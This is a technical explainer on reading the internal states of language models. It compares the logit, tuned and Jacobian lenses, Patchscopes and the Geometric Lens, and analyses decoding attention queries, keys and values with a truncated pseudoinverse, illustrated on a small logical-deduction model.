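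If J_ℓ is the identity, the method reduces to the logit lens. In the example with swapped coordinates, J_ℓ is the swap itself. In the example with two equal coordinates, the derivative with respect to the unused coordinate is zero, so the lens gives that coordinate no weight, however well it predicts the output.

In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how a regression from early to final states differs from a derivative. The regression includes whatever the later layers usually compute from a concept. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that computation, so the derivative stays closer to what the state already holds.

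The later positions matter too. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago at the word "Jordan", before the later words determine which one it will need. The word "basketball" is unlikely to come directly after "Jordan" but may well come later. Nanda points out that in Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, versions of the lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

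Averaging over texts separates a state's general effect on the output from its effect in a particular sentence. The resulting matrix is an approximation that may not fit any individual text well, and Nanda expects its readout to omit some concepts and include others that aren't there.

### Tests with known intermediate steps

To test the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues used six kinds of prompts, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. Each prompt had a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They chose one position in each prompt and recorded the highest rank each lens gave the intermediate word at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations and larger for the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the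 intermediate words for associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

In one example, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, and the text it wrote showed none of the calculation. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven". In the last layers, it showed the rest of the word.

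Interventions gave similar results. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for that word.

The correction works only from a certain depth:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Readings |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | No lens gives meaningful tokens |
| About 38–58% | The Jacobian lens starts to show intermediate steps, while the logit lens mostly does not |
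| About 62–92% | The logit lens shows many of the same steps |
| Last few layers | All three lenses show the next token |

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the first third of the network lacks content that could be expressed in words or has such content in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't decode.

The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. For most of the network, its distribution was further from the model's final distribution than the logit lens's was. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, since the lens is not meant to anticipate the output. The argument is reasonable, but it means the case for the lens depends on the tests with known intermediate steps and on the interventions.

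### Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

One person posted a replication on GPT-2 to an internet forum, with negative results. It compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on the two smallest GPT-2 models, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each lens ranked the vocabulary for 60 new prompts and was scored by the median rank it gave the model's own top next token.

In the smaller model, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median ranks were between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's were in the thousands at early layers and fell to about 5 to 38 only in the last two. In the larger model, the two lenses were within one rank of each other at the first layer, and the logit lens did better at the other 22.

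Sample size is probably not the main explanation. The first Jacobian matrices came from only 30 sequences, but refitting them on 150 made little difference, and Gurnee and colleagues' lens outperformed both alternatives in Sonnet 4.5 with as few as 10. A small model could need more, however. The implementation also passed two checks: it reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_ℓ was the identity, and its derivatives matched those from small numerical changes to the state.

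Skipping the first tokens of each sequence when averaging had a greater effect. Skipping 16 positions lowered the Jacobian lens's average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 lowered it to 408. The states at the start of a text can be unusually large, as in the attention sinks that Cancedda studied, and may distort the average. Even with the best setting, the Jacobian lens performed far worse than the logit lens.

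The scores depend heavily on token frequency. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant β, which W_U turns into a fixed bonus for each token, and this bonus correlated at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. Without the bonus, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 25,000. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens, but much of its apparent success at that layer came from favouring common tokens.

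Another variation shows that the score can be misleading. It kept only the largest 1% of entries in the Jacobian matrix and beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, mainly commas, spaces and similar filler.

The replication found the same weakness in next-token prediction that Gurnee and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5. A second test challenges their account more directly, because the Jacobian lens is supposed to capture words that a model may say later. At layer 9 of the smaller GPT-2, it also predicted the following five tokens worse, by 8 to 9 nats each, which means it gave them probabilities thousands of times lower. In the larger model, the gap grew from 5 nats for the nearest of these tokens to about 7 for the furthest. However, the replication did not test known intermediate steps, and the tokens that happen to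 come next in a text are a poor substitute for them. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The results are a good reason not to use the Jacobian lens to predict GPT-2's output, but they don't show whether it finds intermediate concepts in larger models.

Nanda and two collaborators ran tests closer to the original ones on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 sequences of 128 tokens. They had to write new questions suited to this model. The multilingual and misspelling tests replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to the team's own errors or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step questions, changing the direction for the final answer worked better than changing the direction for the intermediate step. A pair such as France and Paris may be so closely related in the model that this test cannot separate them. Nanda still considers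 the core claims replicated. The Qwen results support the lens for some tasks, but the evidence is weaker for multi-step reasoning.

### Letting a model process the state further

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks a model to describe the state. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, summarise the procedure, which has four steps:

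1. Store the state to be decoded.
2. Write a prompt that leads the model to name or describe something, such as "The multi-tokens present here are".
3. Run a model on this prompt and insert the stored state at a chosen layer and position.
4. Read the text that the model generates.

The answer can be several tokens long, so this method suits names, phrases and facts that have no single token. The answer also depends on the researcher's choice of model, prompt, layer and position. The generating model may add information that the original state did not contain, or produce an answer from the prompt alone. Running the same prompt with an unrelated state helps to detect answers that come only from the prompt.

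Ma and Wolfinger's own method, the Geometric Lens, needs neither a prompt nor training. It removes the context from all later processing:

1. Take the state at layer ℓ and position i.
2. In every head from layer ℓ onwards, set the attention weight on position i to 1 and all others to 0.
3. Run the remaining layers. Each head now adds its OV matrix times the position's own normalised state, and the MLPs work as usual.
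4. Read the top token at the output.

The name comes from the geometry of the output layer. W_U divides the space of final states into regions, one for each token that can rank first, and the remaining layers send each early state to one of them. Ma and Wolfinger define the concept encoded in an early state as the token whose region that state reaches.

That definition differs from what the state contains at its own layer. At the first position of a text, a token can attend only to itself, so the second step changes nothing and the lens returns the model's actual output at every layer, even when little of the computation has taken place. At later positions, the lens makes heads that would normally attend to the start marker move information from the position itself, and the later layers may never have received the resulting states in training.

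Ma and Wolfinger compared three methods for reading Phi-2, a 32-layer model, on questions about countries. The logit lens's predictions still fluctuated between layers 25 and 32. Patchscopes settled on the final answer around layer 18, which they call premature. The Geometric Lens stayed stable once it reached the correct token. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true meaning of an intermediate state, so settling early is not necessarily an error and a stable reading is not necessarily accurate.

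The Geometric Lens is better for testing whether a position already has enough information to produce an answer without more information from the context. Ma and Wolfinger report that it can recover a correct fact even when the prompt contains interfering information. Patchscopes is better when the content may take more than one token to express, or when the researcher wants to ask about a particular property.

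### Choosing a lens

| Question | Lens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is there anything readable in this state? | Logit lens | Unreadable early layers |
| How well does this state predict the model's output? | Tuned lens | Predictions from information that the model does not use |
| Which unspoken intermediate words does it hold? | Jacobian lens | Noise in early layers and perhaps in small models |
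| What would this position produce without more context? | Geometric Lens | States unlike those in training |
| Which phrase or fact does it hold? | Patchscopes | Answers that come from the prompt |

The best readout can change from one layer to the next. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that passes its states through the same four blocks repeatedly and then through two output blocks. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs a state through those output blocks before unembedding it. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the fourth block's state into words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state into digits. After the first block, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one lens could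 have concluded that one of the blocks held no numbers.

When two lenses give the same token, they often share the step that produced it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all use the same final normalisation and W_U, so they share any resulting bias towards common tokens or English. In the last few layers, they agree because there is hardly anything left to correct.

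Disagreement between the lenses can be more informative than agreement. If the Jacobian lens shows "Mars" and the tuned lens shows "red", the state may hold the intermediate step "Mars", from which the answer "red" is already predictable. If both lenses show "Mars", one can check for a shared bias by applying them to states from unrelated texts at the same layer. If "Mars" ranks just as high there, the agreement is not evidence about the original text.

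## Mapping queries, keys and values back with a truncated pseudoinverse

The logit lens and its corrected versions start from a state, so decoding a query, key or value first requires mapping it back to a vector that looks like a state. In *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) describe how their truncated pseudoinverse does this.

### The procedure

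Let W be W_Q, W_K or W_V, and let z = Wx be the query, key or value to decode. As before, x is the state after the layer's normalisation.

1. Compute the SVD, W = UΣVᵀ, and sort the singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, σ_d from largest to smallest.
2. Choose a truncation threshold τ between 0 and 1, and find the smallest k for which s_k = (σ_1 + … + σ_k) / (σ_1 + … + σ_d) is at least τ.
3. Take the first k columns of U and V as U_k and V_k, and put the k largest singular values in a diagonal matrix Σ_k. The truncated pseudoinverse is W_k⁺ = V_k Σ_k⁻¹ U_kᵀ.
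4. Multiply the query, key or value by it, which gives a vector the size of a state, x̂ = W_k⁺ z.
5. Apply the logit lens to this vector, W_U norm(x̂), and report the top tokens.

The first three steps use only the weights, so they run once per matrix, no matter how many texts one reads. Steps 4 and 5 consist of two matrix multiplications and a normalisation.

Many models add a bias, making the query Wx + b. Step 4 would turn this bias into a fixed vector W_k⁺b, which pulls every reading towards the same tokens whatever the text. Subtracting b first prevents this. In a model with rotary position encoding, z has to be the query or key before the rotation, because the model applies the rotation after multiplying by W.

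One can apply the gain of the layer's own normalisation to the state or fold it into W without changing the model's output. But folding it in changes the singular values of W, so truncation may keep different directions. A report of a decoded query should therefore state whether it folded in the gain.

### The result is a projection of the state

Substituting z = Wx shows what the first four steps compute:

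W_k⁺Wx = V_k Σ_k⁻¹ U_kᵀ U Σ Vᵀ x = V_k V_kᵀ x

The columns of U are orthonormal, so U_kᵀU keeps the first k coordinates and drops the rest. This leaves only the Σ_k part of Σ, which Σ_k⁻¹ cancels. V_kᵀx contains the state's components along the k input directions. V_k sums those directions, weighted by the components, which gives the projection of the state onto the kept subspace.

Projecting the normalised state directly therefore gives the same reading without the query. Computing it both ways is a useful check on the code. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the cause is usually an unsubtracted bias or a transposed matrix.

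With no truncation, V_kV_kᵀ is the identity matrix for a square invertible W, and the procedure returns the plain logit lens reading of x. A query, a key and a value from the same position would then all decode to the same ranking of tokens, even in an induction head, where the key and the value at B's position should read differently. Any difference between the readings comes from the directions that truncation removes. (A head with fewer dimensions than the stream already loses some directions without truncation.)

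Truncating the pseudoinverse serves only to select directions, so the quality of the reading depends on which directions are kept. In other fields, people truncate to control noise, because dividing by a very small singular value magnifies measurement error. That reason hardly applies here, since the query is exact up to rounding and the division restores the state's original coordinate.

### An example with four tokens

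Suppose the vocabulary consists of A, B, C and D, their directions have length one and stand at right angles, and there is no normalisation. The state is

x = 1.0A + 0.9B

The plain logit lens decodes it as A. Let W have the input directions B, C, A and D, in that order, with singular values 4, 2, 1.2 and 0.8. These add up to 8, so the cumulative shares s_1 to s_4 are 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00.

The query has coordinates (3.6, 0, 1.2, 0) along W's output directions. The 3.6 comes from B (4 × 0.9), and the 1.2 comes from A (1.2 × 1.0). B contributes three times as much to the query as A does, although the state contains slightly more of A.

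A threshold of 0.75 keeps two directions, B and C. The pseudoinverse divides 3.6 by 4 and returns 0.9B, so the decoded token is B. With the same model, text and query, a threshold of 0.90 also keeps A. The pseudoinverse then returns the full state, 1.0A + 0.9B, and the decoded token is A.

B's lead in the query disappears at the higher threshold because the pseudoinverse divides each coordinate by its singular value. The singular values therefore affect only which directions are kept, and each kept direction is restored to its original size. Once A, B and C are all kept, swapping the singular values 4 and 1.2 would not change the reading.

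The keys play no part in the reading either. The score between this query and a key k is a sum over the output directions u_i:

qᵀk = Σ_i σ_i (v_iᵀx)(u_iᵀk)

where v_i is the input direction that belongs to u_i. If the key is (1, 0, 0, 0) along those output directions, the score is 3.6 and comes entirely from B. If the key is (0, 0, 1, 0), the score is 1.2 and comes entirely from A. With a threshold of 0.75, the query decodes to B in both cases. Its reading describes the part of the state that W_Q amplifies most, which may not be the part that made the head attend to a given position. Decoding a value has the same limitation, because W_O may ignore part of the value.

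A third weakness is that the probability of a decoded token doesn't show how much of the state survived the projection, because normalisation rescales whatever is left. For example, the state 1.0A + 0.01B contains almost no B, and projecting it at a threshold of 0.75 leaves 0.01B. RMSNorm without a gain rescales this to 2B, just as it rescales 0.9B, so "B" gets a probability of 71% in both cases. Reporting the share of the state's length that survives, ‖V_kV_kᵀx‖ / ‖x‖, helps to distinguish them, since it is 67% for the original state and 1% for this one.

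The example is also favorable to the method because each input direction is exactly one token. Suppose W's only kept direction were 0.6B + 0.8C instead. The original state's component along it is 0.54, so the projection is 0.324B + 0.432C, and the decoded token is C, even though the state contains no C. Projecting onto a mixed direction can thus introduce a token that was in neither the state nor the query.

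### Reading back with the transpose

One can also multiply the query by Wᵀ instead of a pseudoinverse. This gives

Wᵀz = WᵀWx = V Σ² Vᵀ x

The transpose requires no threshold and removes only directions whose singular value is zero, but it weights each direction by the square of its singular value. In the four-token example, B scores 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 and A scores 1.44 × 1.0 = 1.44, so the decoded token is B.

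A token with direction e gets the score (We)ᵀ(Wx), which is the dot product of the query that the token alone would produce with the actual query. For example, A alone produces (0, 0, 1.2, 0), and its dot product with the actual query, (3.6, 0, 1.2, 0), is 1.44. The transpose readback therefore ranks tokens by how closely their queries match the actual query, with an advantage for tokens that produce long queries.

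With that advantage, B ranks first even if the state contains 1.0A and only slightly more than 0.09B. A few large singular values may therefore produce the same tokens for very different texts. A compromise is to map back with VUᵀz, which leaves out the singular values and so weights each direction by σ rather than σ². This gives B 3.6 and A 1.2, the same proportions as in the query.

Transposes have a longer history in this kind of work than truncated pseudoinverses. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, decoded the weights of GPT-2 medium without running the model on any text. Among other things, they multiplied each row of W_Q by the embedding matrix, which GPT-2 also uses for its output, and read off the top tokens. The transpose readback is a sum of these same rows, with the query's coordinates as weights:

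W_Qᵀq = Σ_j q_j w_j

where w_j is row j of W_Q. Each reading of a single row is what the transpose would return for a query with one nonzero coordinate.

The same paper's argument against pseudoinverses does not count against Maltoni and Ferrara's method. It concerns the embedding matrix, which Dar and colleagues needed to invert to get from vocabulary scores back to a state. They kept only the top few scores because a person can't read a ranking of 50,000 tokens. Those few scores represented the original vector poorly when they used the pseudoinverse, but acceptably well when they used the transpose. Maltoni and Ferrara apply the pseudoinverse of W_Q to the complete query, before any scores are dropped.

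The pseudoinverse suits questions about how the state is composed within the subspace that W reads, while the transpose suits questions about which tokens dominate the query. If both give the same token, the result at least doesn't depend on the choice of readback. If they differ, as they do in the example at a threshold of 0.90, the singular values behind each token are worth checking.

### Do the largest singular values mark what the head uses?

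Maltoni and Ferrara call the directions that truncation discards "low-relevance components". *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) provides some support for this. It compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. The singular values of a large random matrix follow a known distribution, the Marchenko-Pastur law, which has an upper bound. Query, key and value matrices had some singular values far above that bound. The corresponding input directions overlapped strongly with the principal axes of the states that the matrices receive, which suggests that training had shaped these directions.

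Staats and colleagues tested whether the smaller singular values matter by deleting a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of one type in Pythia and measuring the rise in perplexity. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. For the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values raised it less, but these values still contributed. Truncation therefore removes information that the model uses, though less per direction than removing the largest singular values would.

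Small singular values seem to matter more after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth from BERT's matrices before fine-tuning the model on yes/no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but removing the same tenth afterward reduced accuracy sharply. A threshold that works for a base model may therefore remove too much from its fine-tuned version. These experiments don't establish how much small singular values matter for decoding, because each matrix combined all the heads of a layer and perplexity doesn't show which tokens a deleted direction would have contributed.

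A more basic difficulty is that the model's behaviour doesn't determine the singular values of W_Q. If W_Q is multiplied by an invertible matrix M and W_K is adjusted to match, the exact pseudoinverse gives the same reading, but the truncated one may not. In the four-token example, suppose M multiplies the query's coordinate along A's output direction by 5, and the key's matching coordinate is divided by 5. Every attention score stays the same, but the singular value for A rises from 1.2 to 6, and the sum of the singular values rises to 12.8. The values for A and B now make up 78% of the sum, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps these two, and the decoded token changes from B to A.

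Only changes that stretch some directions more than others have this effect. If M is a rotation, or multiplies the whole query by one number, the kept subspace remains the same.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how badly the problem can distort another measurement, the ranking of attention heads by gradient size. Two versions of one ELECTRA sentiment classifier made identical predictions but had different scales inside their heads. Pruning the lowest-ranked heads left one version with 50.92% accuracy and the other with 94.84%. Kim's remedy is to change W_Q and W_K by some M, confirm that the outputs are the same, repeat the measurement and check whether the result has changed. This audit works equally well for decoded queries.

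Training may remove much of this freedom. For a given QK matrix, the common penalty on squared weights is smallest when W_Q and W_K have the same singular values and the same output directions. The input directions of W_Q are then singular vectors of the QK matrix, and truncating W_Q keeps those with the largest singular values. Kim found that the paired matrices in eight public models were close to equal in size, needing scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 to balance them. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns only the overall size of each matrix, not its individual directions.

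If a head is balanced in this way, a result in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) supports truncation. In its toy model, each state was a sum of feature vectors, and a head had to attend whenever one feature appeared in the query's state and a paired feature appeared in the key's. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one pair, the trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, all the paired features lined up with singular vectors, and pairs that needed higher scores had larger singular values. In this setting, keeping the largest singular values keeps the features that matter most for attention.

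The theory that Franco and colleagues developed also indicates when this should fail. For a single pair, training makes the query-side singular vector proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ x_1

where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the query's state and x_1 is the feature that triggers attention. If the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points along x_1. If they don't, the inverse tilts it away from x_1, and a projection onto it can raise unrelated tokens, as the mixed direction of B and C did. Embeddings like those of GPT-Neo, nearly all of which point the same way, are far from evenly spread.

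### Choosing the threshold

For their puzzle model, whose matrices are 128 × 128, Maltoni and Ferrara report these settings:

| Matrix | Best threshold | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_V | 0.75 to 0.85 | About 50 of 128 |
| W_K | 0.95 to 0.99 | About 110 of 128 |

They call these thresholds optimal without giving a criterion, and they leave automatic tuning to future work. The threshold can determine which token the method gives. In the four-token example, a researcher who expected B could justify 0.75, and one who expected A could justify 0.90. If a researcher tunes the threshold until the expected token appears, its appearance is no longer evidence. It is safer to choose the threshold on one set of texts and then report how often the method gives the expected token on another.

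Projecting keys onto 110 of 128 directions doesn't remove much. If a state has no tendency to lie inside or outside the kept subspace, its projection keeps on average 110/128, or 86%, of its squared length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.93 between the state and its projection. For queries and values, which keep 50 directions, the cosine similarity is about 0.62. The decoded key will probably agree with the plain logit lens most of the time, whatever the head does. It adds information only where the two disagree, so it is best shown beside the plain reading.

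By the Marchenko-Pastur law, thresholds from 0.75 to 0.85 would keep roughly 62 to 77 directions in a random 128 × 128 matrix, and thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 would keep roughly 98 to 115. The trained W_Q and W_V keep only about 50, so they are more concentrated than a random matrix. W_K keeps 110, which is about what a random matrix would keep. The trained W_K may still differ from a random matrix in its largest singular values, but a threshold this high would not reveal the difference.

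Removing the same share of the summed singular values can also have very different effects on different matrices. Staats and colleagues used this measure on small image classifiers. Removing 80% of the sum from two layers of a fully trained network reduced its accuracy from 53.5% to 50%. In a network whose first two layers had kept their random starting weights, the same removal reduced accuracy from 46% to chance. A threshold chosen for one matrix is therefore a poor guide to the right threshold for another, even in the same model.

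### Summed singular values or summed squares

Step 2 could use squared singular values instead:

r_k = (σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (σ_1² + … + σ_d²)

Squares favour the largest values, so the same threshold usually keeps fewer directions. Here are both measures for the four-token example:

| k | Direction added | Share of sum | Share of squares | Score of A | Score of B | Decoded token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
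| 1 | B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| 2 | C | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| 3 | A | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 4 | D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |

A threshold of 0.90 gives A when applied to the sum of the singular values and B when applied to the sum of their squares, so two researchers who both report keeping "90%" could publish different readings of the same query.

Squaring the singular values makes r_k easier to interpret. If the state's coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, r_k would be the share of the query's average squared length that comes from the kept directions. The plain sum has no comparable meaning for queries, but it is the more cautious choice because it keeps more of the small singular values whose importance Staats and colleagues documented.

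Real states are not uncorrelated, and some input directions hardly ever occur in them. In the example, C has the second-largest singular value but contributes nothing to the query, because the state contains no C. One can take this into account by running the model on a sample of text and ranking the directions by what they actually contribute:

c_i = σ_i² × average of (v_iᵀx)²

For the single state in the example, B accounts for 90% of the query's squared length and A for 10%, while C and D contribute nothing. Computing this ranking takes one pass over the sample. The ranking still doesn't account for the keys, and it would change if M stretched some directions more than others. If the states have a large constant component, as GPT-Neo's embeddings appear to, subtracting the average state first keeps that component from taking the top places in the ranking.

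### Reporting a sweep

Since no criterion clearly wins, the best practice is to report the decoded token for a whole range of thresholds. This is cheap, because each additional direction only adds one term to the projection:

x̂_k = x̂_{k−1} + (v_kᵀx) v_k

For a 128-dimensional head, computing all 128 readings of a query takes little more work than computing one. Sweeping over k is better than sweeping over τ, because several values of τ can keep the same number of directions, and a tiny change in τ can add another direction. In the example, τ = 0.75 keeps two directions and τ = 0.76 keeps three, which changes the token.

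It helps to record the top token at each k, its lead over the runner-up and the share of the state's length that the projection retains. If the top token changes when v_k is added, that direction is responsible for the change. In the example, this is the third direction, which consists purely of A. In a real head, decoding v_k and its negative by themselves (the SVD leaves the sign open) can show whether the direction represents a recognisable token or a mixture.

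For a square invertible matrix, the sweep always ends at the plain logit lens reading. A token that leads from the middle of the sweep to the end may therefore lead only because it is the state's top token. A token that leads over a long stretch at smaller k and then gives way to another is more interesting, because the matrix gives it more weight than the state's own top token. This is the pattern to expect from a value that reads as B at a position where the full state decodes to A. If a token leads only between, say, 48 and 53 directions, a single reading at k = 50 would present it as the content of the query, while the sweep would show that a small change in k removes it from the lead.

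## Results on a small deduction model, compared with chance

Maltoni and Ferrara developed the truncated pseudoinverse while studying one small model that suits the method unusually well. The model solves puzzles whose solutions are known step by step, so we know in advance which letter a head should search for and which letter it should move. This makes it easier than in most large models to tell whether a decoded query, key or value is right.

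### The puzzle and the model

Each puzzle lists five implications in shuffled order and asks whether a sixth follows from them. In this example, the query comes after the bar:

C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E | A>F

The answer is yes because A leads to B, B to C, and so on up to F. The model learned in training to write out the chain (A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F) before answering 1 for yes or 0 for no.

The letters come from a set of 20. To make a negative puzzle, Maltoni and Ferrara took a chain of five rules and replaced one letter in one rule with a letter from outside the chain, which breaks the path. They made positive puzzles by changing the query of a negative puzzle, so that the two kinds look alike. There are about 469 billion possible negative puzzles and the training set had 3,072 examples, so memorisation can't explain success on new puzzles.

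The resemblance matters because it removes a shortcut. In an earlier version of the data, only the negative puzzles contained the extra letter, and a two-layer model that had to answer without writing out the chain solved the puzzles by counting the different letters in the prompt. Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in this model. With the corrected data, training on answers alone failed. Even a model with six layers and eight heads per layer, trained on up to 150,000 examples, only memorised its training set and guessed on new puzzles.

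The model they decoded is a reduced version of NanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT. It has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, states of 128 numbers, and 144,384 parameters in total. Its vocabulary has 28 tokens, each a single character: the 20 letters, the two answers and six other symbols.

Only about 20% of training runs converged within 250 epochs (passes through the training set), and the analysis covers models from those runs. The other converged models that Maltoni and Ferrara examined worked in much the same way. Their analysis therefore provides little evidence about what the failed runs learned.

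### Completing a rule

Suppose the model has written "A>B,B>" and must now write C. The mechanism resembles an induction head:

1. In the first layer, the position of the last ">" receives a copy of B, the letter before it. In the prompt, the position of C in the rule B>C also receives a copy of B.
2. In the second layer, the head computes a query at the last ">". It decodes to B.
3. The key at C's position in the prompt also decodes to B, so the head attends there.
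4. The value at that position decodes to C. The head writes it, and the model outputs C.

In the standard induction head, the token to find and the token to move are neighbours. Here the ">" separates them, so the first layer has to copy the first letter of a rule two positions forward.

As in the standard case, the key and the value come from one state that holds two tokens, so decoding them separately could add information here.

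### Chaining rules and giving the answer

After "A>B," the model has to begin a new rule with B. The head searches the prompt for a rule that starts with B, so the query and the key should both decode to B. The value should too, because B is also the letter to write. These readings can confirm that the head searched for the right letter, but not that the method separates what a head matches from what it moves.

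At the end, the model has to compare the last letter of its chain with the last letter of the query, F in both cases. The answer, 1, appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying a letter can't produce it. Maltoni and Ferrara trace this step to further attention links, and the course of one training run suggests that these links form a circuit of their own. The run had two sudden jumps in accuracy before it converged around epoch 65:

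| Epoch | Accuracy | What already worked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | Completing and chaining, but only for the first rules of a chain |
| 50 | 60% | Completing and chaining for whole chains |
| About 65 | Near 100% | The final answer as well |

At epoch 50, the model wrote every chain correctly, but its final answer was right only 54.7% of the time. Five of the attention links behind the answer hadn't yet formed.

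The second layer has only one head, so the same W_Q, W_K and W_V are used to complete rules, chain them and give the answer. Maltoni and Ferrara consider it a new observation that one head can implement several induction heads and other circuits. Decoding therefore needs a single truncation of each matrix to work for all three tasks. A direction that matters only for the final answer could fall below the threshold because the other two tasks dominate the largest singular values.

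### Ranks over 4,096 new puzzles

To check whether the example was typical, Maltoni and Ferrara measured how well the readings matched the expected tokens on 4,096 new examples. A rank of 1 means the expected token came first.

| | Completing a rule | Chaining rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expected query, key and value in the example | B, B, C | B, B, B |
| Average rank of the copied token under the logit lens | 1.072 | 1.011 |
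| Attention on the expected link | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Average rank of the expected token in the query | 1.006 | 1.000 |
| Average rank of the expected token in the key | 1.040 | 1.015 |
| Average rank of the expected token in the value | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The average rank limits how often a reading can have failed. Each failure adds at least 1 to the sum of the ranks, so an average of 1.040 means that the key gave the wrong token in at most 4.0% of cases. The limit is 0.6% for the query in rule completion. It is below one case in 2,000 for the values, because with a higher failure rate their average rank would not round to 1.000.

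A head writes a mixture of values weighted by attention, so decoding only one value could be misleading if others had large weights. Here, about 99% of the attention is on one link, so the mixture is almost the same as that link's value, and decoding that value describes nearly everything the head moves.

### What the pseudoinverse adds to the logit lens

Decoding the keys adds little, because the logit lens already puts the copied letter first in at least 92.8% of cases in rule completion and 98.9% in chaining. Decoding improves the average rank from 1.072 to 1.040 in rule completion and worsens it from 1.011 to 1.015 in chaining. The comparison is approximate, because the lens figures may include copies on the query's side. Such small changes are to be expected when the kept subspace has about 110 of the 128 dimensions.

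W_K may need so many directions only in this model. *Q-First* (2026) measured the stable rank of the query, key and value matrices in Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model with states of 1,024 numbers. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it is low when a few directions dominate. It was 47.6 for queries, 44.1 for keys and 145.5 for values, so the value matrix was the least concentrated, rather than the key matrix as in the puzzle model. This comparison is rough because the measures differ. *Q-First* also reports stable ranks of 350.7, 258.9 and 257.6 for randomly initialised matrices, because even a random matrix scores far below 1,024, which could be mistaken for structure.

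Queries and values keep only about 50 dimensions, so their readings can differ more from the lens reading, but the query still tends to agree with the lens. The state at the ">" holds both the symbol itself and the copied B. The lens usually ranks the copied letter first, and the query decodes to the same letter.

In rule completion, however, decoding the value with the pseudoinverse reveals something that the top token of the state does not. At the last letter of B>C, the lens usually ranks the copied B first, ahead of C, but the value almost always decodes to C. The key at the same position decodes to B. The result for the value agrees with the task, since C is the letter the model has to write next.

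Maltoni and Ferrara considered the top two tokens of a state. A careful reader of the lens would probably see both B and C in such a list, but not their separate roles.

### How well would a random subspace do?

Near-perfect ranks are impressive only if a method that uses no information about the head would do worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings need tests against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper reports that a probe on a BERT model with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy.

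The 50 directions kept for decoded queries and values could be unrelated to the task. The following baseline models this possibility by replacing the kept subspace with a random one of the same size. It is a separate calculation, not one of Maltoni and Ferrara's results. It assumes that the 28 token directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, which is possible in 128 dimensions, and it ignores normalisation and position vectors.

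Let P be the projection onto a random subspace with k of d dimensions, and let e_a be the direction of token a. If the state consists only of a, the token's score after the projection is e_aᵀPe_a, which on average is

k / d = 50 / 128 ≈ 0.39

The projection also gives the other 27 tokens small scores, although they weren't in the state. This cross-talk averages zero, with a standard deviation of

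√( k(d − k) / (d(d − 1)(d + 2)) ) ≈ 0.043

The largest of 27 such scores is typically about 0.09, so token a still ranks first by a wide margin, even though the subspace has no particular relation to it. With 10 dimensions, token a's average score would be 0.08 against a standard deviation of 0.024, so it would usually still rank first.

Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles to each other. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.088 here. With random embeddings, the standard deviation of the cross-talk rises to about 0.055, but the token still leads clearly.

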